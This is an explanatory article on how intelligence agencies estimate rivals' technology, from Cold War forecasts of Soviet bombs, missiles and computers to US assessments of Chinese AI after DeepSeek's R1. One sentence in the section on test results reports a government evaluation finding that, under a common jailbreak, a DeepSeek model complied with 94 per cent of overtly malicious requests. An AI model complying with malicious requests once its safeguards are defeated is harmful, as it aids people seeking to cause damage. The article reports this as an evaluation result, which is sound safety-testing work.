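# Scientific and technical intelligence on rival states' AI progress

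## What scientific and technical intelligence is, and who applies it to AI

Scientific and technical intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about foreign science, technology and weapons to judge what another country can do now and will be able to do later. The United States built up the discipline after 1945 to follow Soviet bombs, missiles and radars. Its agencies now apply it to artificial intelligence, above all China's. They want to know how good Chinese AI systems are now, how good they will be in a year or two, and how wrong these estimates might be.

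### Three questions about a rival

A government that asks about a rival's technology may want to know what the rival has, what it could build by a given date, or what it intends to do. Each question calls for different evidence. A photograph can settle whether a missile exists, but a forecast about a missile that is still three years from completion has to rest on stocks of material, budgets, and how long other countries took to do the same job. Intentions are even harder to assess, because only a few people know them and those people can change their minds overnight.

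A CIA report from November 1959 assessed whether France could produce fissionable material and develop, test and manufacture nuclear weapons, and separately estimated when the first test would come. France exploded its first device three months later. The National Security Archive (2013), which published the report, lists its topics as uranium supply, plutonium production and extraction, isotope separation, and weapons research.

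Intention hardly mattered when analysts studied an ally, but it always mattered with the Soviet Union, and they could easily slide from judging capability to judging intention without noticing. The CIA, in a history of its scientific office, lists the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber among the disputed problems of the Cold War, because the range determined whether the aircraft could threaten the continental United States. Analysts could estimate the range by studying the bomber's fuel and airframe, but they could not learn from that work whether Moscow planned to send the bomber there.

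### How analysts make an estimate

The work starts with a question narrow enough to answer. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Poteat, 2014), a memoir by an engineer who joined the CIA in 1959, gives an example. The agency was building OXCART, a spy plane meant to fly above 90,000 feet at more than three times the speed of sound, with as small a radar echo as possible. President Eisenhower would allow no flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that Soviet radars would miss the plane. How faint its echo had to be depended on the radars' transmitter power, the reach of their beams, the sensitivity of their receivers and how many of them there were. The Americans knew none of these, so answering the question meant measuring each one.

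Then comes collection. Agencies draw on human sources, intercepted signals, pictures from aircraft and satellites, captured or salvaged equipment, and open-source intelligence, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain. The CIA had no case officer inside the Soviet Union at the time, so the engineers relied mostly on signals. From a station in northern Iran they pointed antennas at Soviet missiles in test flight and caught the radar beams bouncing off them, some from radars nearly a thousand miles away. They aimed a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey at the moon and listened for reflections of the TALL KING, a new Soviet early-warning radar. As the Earth and moon turned, the radars came into view one at a time and the engineers plotted each position. Aircraft carrying laboratory instruments flew the air corridors to Berlin and measured radiated power. An American attaché photographed a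 TALL KING in East Germany standing on a small brick base, and the CIA got hold of a brick from the local factory, which gave the scale for working out the size of the antenna. (Diplomats call a state's own remote methods of watching another, such as satellites and intercept stations, national technical means.)

Collection rarely yields the quantity that matters, so analysts have to infer it. Listening to a Soviet radar's signals, for example, could not reveal how sensitive its receiver was. Poteat and colleagues therefore fed false echoes into the radars to create ghost aircraft of chosen sizes, while the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, monitored Soviet communications to learn which ghosts the operators reported. The smallest ghost reported gave a combined measure of the radar's sensitivity and its crew's skill. The tests showed that Soviet radars would detect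 the OXCART plane as soon as it came over the horizon, which disappointed everyone on the program. They also showed that Soviet coverage at low altitude was far better than analysts had estimated, and the US bomber force rewrote its war plans.

Missile analysts worked in much the same way. Using photographs and telemetry, the readings that a missile under test radios to its designers, they adjusted a computer model until its simulated flights matched the observed ones. They also relied on Americans who had built similar things at the Livermore and Sandia nuclear laboratories and at the contractor TRW. Where they had no data, they reasoned by analogy. According to the CIA history, an October 1949 memorandum on Soviet air-to-air missiles only extrapolated from what German engineers had been developing.

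Most questions are never answered as fully as those about the radars. Poteat repeats a saying of intelligence veterans, "Estimating is what you do when you don't know and cannot find out." In those cases, a policymaker should receive a range, with a likelihood and a level of confidence. The analytic standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 defined "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95. Confidence describes how good the sources and reasoning behind the judgment are. An analyst can think an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant.

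The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the US agencies' agreed written judgment on a foreign question, often with a forecast. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in the same document. Dissent can grow as evidence accumulates. According to the CIA history, the agencies agreed about Soviet missile capabilities in 1959, but by October 1964 they were arguing over both the capabilities and the number of deployed sites, mainly because they had more data to interpret. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, since the agencies may agree only because they share the same limited evidence.

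### The CIA's scientific offices

The CIA created its Office of Scientific Intelligence on 31 December 1948 by merging a small scientific branch with the nuclear group from its operations side. Earlier that year, a government task force had warned that misjudging an enemy's science could have more "immediate and catastrophic consequences" than failure in any other field of intelligence. Little happened until September 1949, when President Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear explosion. The armed services then objected because they wanted to keep the study of weapons to themselves. A directive of August 1952 largely gave it to them, leaving the CIA's office with basic science, non-military medicine and a share of atomic energy. The office quietly kept building its own weapons expertise, hoping a future director would want it.

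That director, John McCone, set up the Directorate of Science and Technology in August 1963 under Albert Wheelon. It brought the people who designed spy planes and satellites together with the people who interpreted the intelligence these collected. That arrangement ended in November 1976, when the CIA moved the Office of Scientific Intelligence and a newer Office of Weapons Intelligence back to its analysis directorate so that all finished reports would come from one place. On 25 February 1980 it merged the two into an Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, which later became the CIA's centre for weapons, nonproliferation and arms control.

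The reorganizations reflected a real disagreement over whether experts on foreign technology should work with collectors, with other analysts or with the military. The same disagreement has returned with AI, in proposals for new intelligence bodies.

### Who tracks foreign AI now

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The plan would assign this work to the US intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Including the Department of Energy makes sense given the Cold War precedent,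 since it owns the Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

Under a companion recommendation, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would keep comparing how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments have adopted AI tools. This is net assessment, which compares a rival's capabilities with one's own rather than studying the rival alone. A Chinese model's test score, for example, is of little use to a president without the best American score to compare it with.

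Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the agencies have carried out the collection order, because secret collection that is going well should leave little public evidence. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026 and classed 33 as not publicly verifiable.

The agencies gave their fullest public judgment of China in March 2026, in the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) prepared through its National Intelligence Council with every agency taking part. It was the first edition with a separate section on technology, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary by the British institute BISI. The agencies called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and said it aimed to displace American leadership by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global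 threat in new report* (2026) reports that they also judged China to be spreading AI through its economy at scale, using a large talent pool, extensive datasets, state money and foreign partnerships.

These judgments rank China's capabilities and state its goals. They don't estimate the gap between the two countries, in months or by any other measure, and China's 2030 target date is not a forecast that it will succeed by then.

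Most of what the public knows about the CIA's effort comes from its deputy director, Michael Ellis. In May 2025, Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* reported that Ellis ranked China first among the agency's priorities and stressed helping American companies keep their lead in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. That July, some months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised its American competitors, Ellis conceded that the agencies had not watched technological and economic targets well enough in the past, The Washington Times (2025) reported. By 9 April 2026, the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, Ellis said in a speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. These reports can cover semiconductors, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and research. The increase is in the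 volume of reporting and does not show whether the reports have become more accurate.

Ellis's speech of 8 September 2026 caused more trouble. In the milder version reported by MeriTalk, a trade publication, Ellis said that competition with China requires different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information sits in the private sector, outside traditional government and military systems. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, concluded that the CIA therefore counts information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as intelligence. Three days after the speech, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of the "bandit logic of hegemony", demanded an end to all espionage against Chinese enterprises, and threatened measures under China's Counter-Espionage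 Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The spokesperson also charged the United States with double standards, since it has long accused its trading partners of stealing secrets. The charge has some force because Ellis had described the CIA's task as keeping American firms ahead. Passing a Chinese laboratory's methods to a competitor would go beyond the ordinary intelligence work of finding out what the laboratory can do, but Ellis did not propose this in the September remarks as reported.

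The CIA may struggle to collect what it now says it wants. The Global Times commentary cites a claim by China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow". The ministry is responsible for catching spies, so it has an incentive to claim this. But Ellis had also told Axios that adversaries' surveillance technology was making Cold War methods of running human sources much harder to use. If both are even partly right, estimates of Chinese AI will rely heavily on remote methods and open sources.

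Jay Clayton became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, and in October he also took over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He now oversees estimates of Chinese AI and runs policies that those estimates could support or undermine. Combining the roles may save time, but it deserves some suspicion. The usual reason for keeping estimators apart from policymakers is that people shade their findings towards what their boss has already decided, often without meaning to.

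### Why AI is an unusual target

Soviet weapons came from state design bureaus and were tested at closed ranges, but companies build the leading AI systems. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, testifying about the protection of American technology, pointed out that an extraordinary share of what matters strategically is now in private hands, in AI laboratories, chip factories, cloud platforms and data centres. The same is true in China. Outsiders can study a company's customers, investors and job advertisements. But companies make their big technical decisions in internal meetings that may leave no trace in any ministry's files, so an agency used to studying ministries and armies has to learn who matters inside a start-up.

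Much of the technology is public. Chinese developers publish papers, and several release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. This is roughly as if the Soviet Union had given Cold War engineers a whole radar to examine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of several such models. But developers choose what to release and when, so a published model shows only the minimum its developer can do and gives little information about a better one still in training.

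Remote sensing reveals less about AI models than it did about missiles. A missile under test had to radio its readings through open air, where the other side could record them. Training an AI model uses electricity and gives off heat, and satellites can find the buildings where it happens, but neither the heat nor the building shows how capable the model is.

A missile silo has one use, so a new row of silos helped analysts narrow down what a rival intended. The same AI chips can run a shopping assistant or sort drone footage, and the March threat assessment noted that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. Analysts who estimate a rival's compute, meaning the processing power available to train and run AI models, can put some limits on what the rival could build, but they learn almost nothing about its intentions.

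### China's monitoring of foreign science

China has its own intelligence effort, much of which relies on reading open sources. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body founded in 1956, lawfully gathers foreign papers, patents and technical reports and passes the results to Chinese researchers and officials. American accounts put more weight on illicit collection. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes intelligence officers, companies and students who turn legitimate exchange into theft. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) carried a report that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese firms acquire and smuggle advanced chips and to collect intelligence on the semiconductor industry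 and its supply chains. Defense One (2026) reported in July that the White House and large American AI companies also accuse Chinese firms of covert distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains part of the other's ability. Distillation requires access to the American product but no agent inside the company, and it gives the Chinese developer a better model along with whatever it learns about the American one.

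## How earlier estimates of rivals' technology turned out

American agencies forecast Soviet technology throughout the Cold War, and enough of their forecasts are now public to compare with what the Soviet Union built. In one case, the Soviets developed a technology nearly four years earlier than forecast. In another, the agencies expected at least 35 times as many missile launchers as the Soviets had.

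### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 6 July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 the most probable (CIA, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, 1948). The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army and Air Force agreed, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

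Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the test. That understates the error even when it is measured from the earliest date, which was never the forecast.

The analysts had very little direct evidence, because Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began and the security police ran the sites. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the indirect methods they used. They treated uranium as the limit on the programme and estimated Soviet ore supplies from prewar geological surveys. They also based their estimates on the timeline of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942, 31 months before its first test. Adding 31 months to June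 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

Better evidence was already coming in from a chemical engineer, who reported from December 1946 that a works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium for shipment east. Within weeks the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts wrote in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but they set the idea aside because they believed the Soviet Union had too little ore for a project of that size. The ore estimate was less reliable than the calcium evidence, because by 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts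 had no direct evidence of.

American analysts also expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. The Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, and they had spies inside the American project and German scientists working for them. Burr estimates that spying saved them a year or two, but the CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that it had gained them nothing. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee relied mainly on the same assumption about uranium and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

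The Americans were much better at detecting the first Soviet atomic test than at predicting it. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and scientists determined from the dust that a plutonium bomb had exploded in the last days of August. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts who were out of touch with this work repeated the forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. By October, Air Force intelligence was overestimating Soviet capability. It judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, though the Soviets still had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

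### Sputnik

US intelligence forecasts of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, were good, though many people remember the launch as a failure of warning. In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the agencies predicted that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought the Soviets might do it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no expense, which proved too early. In a second estimate in March 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviets could launch before the end of the year, and Sputnik went up on 4 October.

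The first Soviet satellite was easier to forecast than the Soviet bomb because Moscow had announced it. In 1955 the American and Soviet governments both said they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Analysts therefore knew the intention and the rough deadline, and only had to judge whether the rocket would be ready.

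Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, had urged the government since 1954 to launch a satellite before the Soviet Union did, for the sake of prestige. President Eisenhower nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard project over an Army proposal that was expected to be ready about a year sooner. Vanguard promised better instruments and kept the satellite separate from military missiles. A peaceful scientific satellite would also help establish a right to fly over other countries in space, which Eisenhower wanted for later spy satellites. Five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he said that it had raised his apprehensions "not one iota".

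Before Sputnik, newspaper readers could have known that the Soviets were planning a satellite. On the morning of the launch, *The New York Times* carried a front-page report of a Soviet scientist's briefing on rockets. But the US government had kept secret both its forecast of the launch and its decision not to race, so the public and the press mistook a policy choice for an intelligence failure. The government knew the likely year of the launch but not the day, though an exact date would not have sped up Vanguard, the US satellite program.

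### The missile gap

Eisenhower worried more about the rocket that launched Sputnik than about the satellite itself. In August 1957 the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. To check the claim, analysts took the weight Moscow reported for its second satellite, 1,120 pounds, and worked out how powerful the engines had to be and how far a similar rocket could send a warhead.

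In December 1957, the agencies forecast in a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, that the Soviets would have their first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten and 500 within two or three years, possibly as early as mid-1960.

These estimates rested on four launches from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had carried satellites. The agencies had no direct evidence of preparations for mass production or of any launch sites outside the range, so they estimated the cost of a hypothetical programme. They assumed 500 missiles at 50 launching facilities and a peak output of about 40 missiles a month. The programme would cost 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars, depending mainly on how strong a blast the sites had to withstand, and the Soviet economy could afford any version. The agencies wrote that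 they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily and had no evidence that Moscow was planning such a programme.

That last admission appeared about twenty pages into the document, and the conclusions also circulated separately without it. There the agencies stated that the Soviet Union "will seek to acquire a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", which a footnote defined as 500 missiles. An official who had only those pages could easily have mistaken a calculation of what the Soviets could afford for a forecast of what they would build.

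Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that ICBMs were in mass production. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, found in an internal history (reprinted in Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*) that the agency's missile specialists had accepted the claim as fact.

Observation of the test range gave the first reason for doubt. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected the Soviets to complete 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959. When the panel met that August, the Soviets had completed 25, and it concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The agencies accepted this in their next major forecast, approved in February 1960. That forecast was the first to concentrate on launchers, since a missile without one is of little use in a war. Parkinson and Potter later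 compared it with the number of launchers the Soviets had actually deployed.

| Date | Launchers deployed | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected that the change was a trick. Estimating intentions was the better approach, but the agencies had no good evidence of them. They were still projecting from factory output, assuming one plant for the low end of their range and two for the high end. Their estimate of the number of Soviet missiles in mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

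The Air Force agreed with the other agencies about the next year or so but disagreed about the Soviet goal. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that Moscow wanted decisive military superiority, while most of the others expected it to stop at a force large enough to deter an attack or strike first. In August 1960 the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 to 700 launchers. The CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy forecast 200. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), their forecasts for mid-1961 had been 200, 150 and 50 respectively.

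Bird and Bird blame much of this error on money, because predicting a large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's claim on the defence budget. The services' figures fit their interests, but self-interest cannot explain the whole error, since even the Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and the Soviets had four.

In early 1960, analysts were arguing about what it meant that nobody could find the Soviet missiles. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations, many from a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reasoned from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and that such a large effort should have left signs everywhere. The Air Force answered that the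 agencies had not looked in the right places. This was a fair objection at the time, because the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. U-2 flights over the country ended when the Soviets shot one of the planes down on 1 May 1960.

To settle the matter, the Americans had to show that launchers were absent by photographing most of the places where they could be. Satellites made that possible. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Its pictures were much less sharp, but launch sites in the field looked like those at the test range, so interpreters knew what to search for. By the summer of 1961, satellites had photographed many of the suspected areas and found no ICBM sites there. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain,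 had meanwhile reported that Khrushchev's missile force was largely a bluff. Analysts had also worked out that a newer type of missile had exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, which suggested that the Soviets were already moving on from their first model.

The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961) cut the estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. In June, the agencies had estimated 50 to 100 for mid-1961. The Air Force dissented again, maintaining that there were about 50. Even the new estimate was a little high, although it included launchers at the test range. The agencies later concluded, in an estimate the US State Department has published, that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one complex.

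The agencies had been right that the Soviets could build hundreds of launchers. By September 1961 they estimated that Moscow had 250 to 300 for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. But the first Soviet ICBM was a bad weapon, because its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The agencies now believed that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had taken the continued test flights as a sign that deployment was coming, but the same rocket was also the Soviet space programme's main launch vehicle. The number of ICBMs deployed depended on the leaders' decision, which analysts could not infer from factory capacity or tests.

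Better evidence about the present also improved the forecast. In September 1961 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted about 250. The Soviets had 91. The agencies had started from the launch complexes they believed were under construction, allowed for some they had missed, and worked out how many the Soviets could finish in time. They declined to give any number beyond mid-1963.

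### The Soviet lag in computing

Soviet computing is a closer precedent for AI than missiles are, because computing was a broad civilian technology with military uses and analysts were trying to judge how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 made in the United States.

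Analysts of Soviet computing had much more evidence than the missile analysts of 1957. American experts had examined Soviet machines, Western visitors had been inside the factories, and the analysts had a list of 1,220 installed computers, about a fifth of all that the country had produced. Soviet buyers also kept trying to buy complete Western plants for making integrated circuits, a strong sign that Soviet industry could not make enough of its own. The evidence was weakest on the armed forces. Only 22 machines on the list belonged to military organisations, and the analysts warned that secrecy probably hid others.

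Analysts thought the logical design of Soviet computers was rather good. They saw problems in mass production, unreliable tape drives and printers, a shortage of programmers, and the little help customers got from factories after delivery. They forecast that, with Western equipment, the Soviets might produce a computer suitable for business data by 1975. It would be a copy of a computer that the Americans had mastered producing in 1964.

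Fourteen years later, the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the lag in years. The agency's analysts matched each Soviet civilian product with an American one that did the same job and compared the dates of first delivery. By this measure, the Soviets were at least three years behind in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors, and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The method understates the lag because it ignores how many units are made after the first delivery. The analysts suspected that Soviet microprocessor output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the non-communist world's, and wrote that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead.

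One example shows how far output can fall short of capacity. The Soviets bought a complete Japanese factory in Yerevan to make a type of computer memory, with a rated output of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million. The shortfall was blamed on poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese machinery. An analyst who had counted the factory at its rated capacity would have overestimated its output by a factor of more than twenty.

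The analysts expected the Soviets to fall further behind during the 1980s. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having caught up, so their broad judgment holds. The size of the lag is harder to verify because it depended on what was measured. In a 1983 estimate, which the CIA released as *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, the agencies put Soviet technology for future military systems about five years behind the West in general, and as much as 15 years behind the United States in some areas of computing. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cited Western experts who generally put the lag in information technology as a whole at five to ten years or more. These figures are compatible, but a policymaker who saw only one would have had a poor idea of the lag.

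The lag alone also did not show what the Soviets could do with the computers they had. The analysts based their 1985 comparison on civilian machines. They believed that it also indicated military capability, but they had no firm evidence that any particular Soviet weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor. They judged that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects, provided these needed only small numbers. The shortage mostly affected ordinary users and allies in Eastern Europe.

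### Two verdicts on the record

A decade after the Soviet collapse, the CIA declassified more than 80,000 pages of its analysis and asked scholars to assess it. Their essays appeared in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. Smith's essay, *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, concludes that scientific estimates served policy well once the United States had spy planes, satellites and good signals collection. U-2 photographs showed that a supposed "bomber gap" did not exist, which removed the case for an even larger American bomber fleet. In the 1970s, satellites let Washington check whether Moscow was keeping to arms control agreements, which few officials would have trusted otherwise. Smith was writing for the CIA and acknowledges relying partly on inference and personal insight, because many of the relevant reports were still secret. Even so, the missile estimate of September 1961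 supports the essay's main claim.

On a less flattering reading, the agencies swung between underestimating the Soviets and overestimating them. They expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, and their missile estimates were then far too high. In 1961 they found that Moscow wanted more medium-range missiles than they had supposed. These errors affected American weapons policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, according to Bird and Bird, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and the agencies did not give it a sound basis for choosing among them until 1961.

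Both verdicts fit the evidence, since the worst errors came before the satellites and most of Smith's successes came after the U-2. The type of target also mattered. Missiles, bombers and radars suited the new methods because they are large objects that stand in the open or give off signals. Smith concedes that chemical and biological weapons remained an extraordinarily difficult problem, mainly because of the kind of access collectors needed.

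## The DeepSeek surprise and the testing of Chinese models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

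### What outsiders could have known

DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used AI to trade shares. Chinese journalists wrote glowing profiles of the start-up from 2023, the year it was founded. They described its new office of 1,950 square metres and its goal of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. They also reported that High-Flyer owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before Washington restricted their sale to China in 2022. SemiAnalysis, an American newsletter on the chip industry, wrote about DeepSeek several times. The Cipher Brief argues that even an analyst who had never heard of the company could have found it by following subsidies, because Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing power.

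Some of these clues look stronger in hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups had a large office and a city subsidy. Like the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld, the chips were a stronger clue, because very few Chinese companies owned so many. Still, a hedge fund might have wanted them for trading. The best evidence came from DeepSeek itself, which put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, two months before the full release.

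Some US officials had also heard an accurate forecast of when a competitor would catch up with OpenAI. Before the company released its first reasoning model in September 2024, its staff told the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times reported that DeepSeek caught up about five months later. But the forecast covered competitors in general, and Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

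### Why officials were surprised

The agencies may not have looked. Michael Ellis of the CIA came close to saying so in July 2025, and The Cipher Brief says most collection and analysis still focused on traditional security threats. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024, but using a chatbot is very different from assessing the company that made it.

The agencies may also have known about DeepSeek and failed to warn anyone. Nobody outside government can check this, because the relevant reports are classified. The officials' surprise suggests, but doesn't prove, that no strong warning reached them. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that leaders who have been warned can still be surprised if the warning came too early, seemed improbable or did not suit their plans.

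The explanation with the most public evidence is that American leaders assumed China could only imitate. Riekhof and Lin, in a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, call this a failure of imagination. US export controls had cut Chinese engineers off from the best chips, so they tailored their software closely to the weaker chips they had. The technique was decades old but had fallen out of favour in the United States because faster chips kept arriving. Observers who thought only better hardware could produce better AI therefore underestimated what China could do.

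Riekhof and Lin also claim that R1 did not shock most AI researchers, and they blame officials for talking to those researchers too rarely. OpenAI's reaction counts against the first claim, and The Cipher Brief lists many of the leading American developers among those surprised. If much of the industry shared the assumption, more meetings with industry would have helped less than Riekhof and Lin suggest. The assumption could also explain a lack of intelligence collection, since an agency that expects only copies has little reason to spend money watching a start-up in Hangzhou.

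### How to test a model someone else built

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders could study the model much as they would captured equipment. In 1976, a Soviet pilot defected to Japan in a MiG-25, and American engineers took the fighter apart and found it heavier and less manoeuvrable than many Western analysts had feared.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, does something similar with Chinese models. To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or swap in a different model for the tests. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure its set-up was not lowering the model's performance. It also used Z.ai's recommended instructions for mathematics problems. CAISI's *Assessment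 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without them.

To compare models that have taken many different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task.

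Analysts can run a model's weights to see how it performs, but the weights don't show what data or chips the developer used, or what the work cost. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, and nobody can check that figure by running the model. It covers only the final training run, at chip rental prices, and leaves out earlier experiments.

### What the tests found

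CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to NIST, its parent agency, they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". His department runs the tests, so their design deserves scrutiny as well as their results. In November CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the best Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models.

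The most informative evaluation is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields and committed to that selection before it saw the results. Two benchmarks used questions that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 96–100% |
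| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessors and was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

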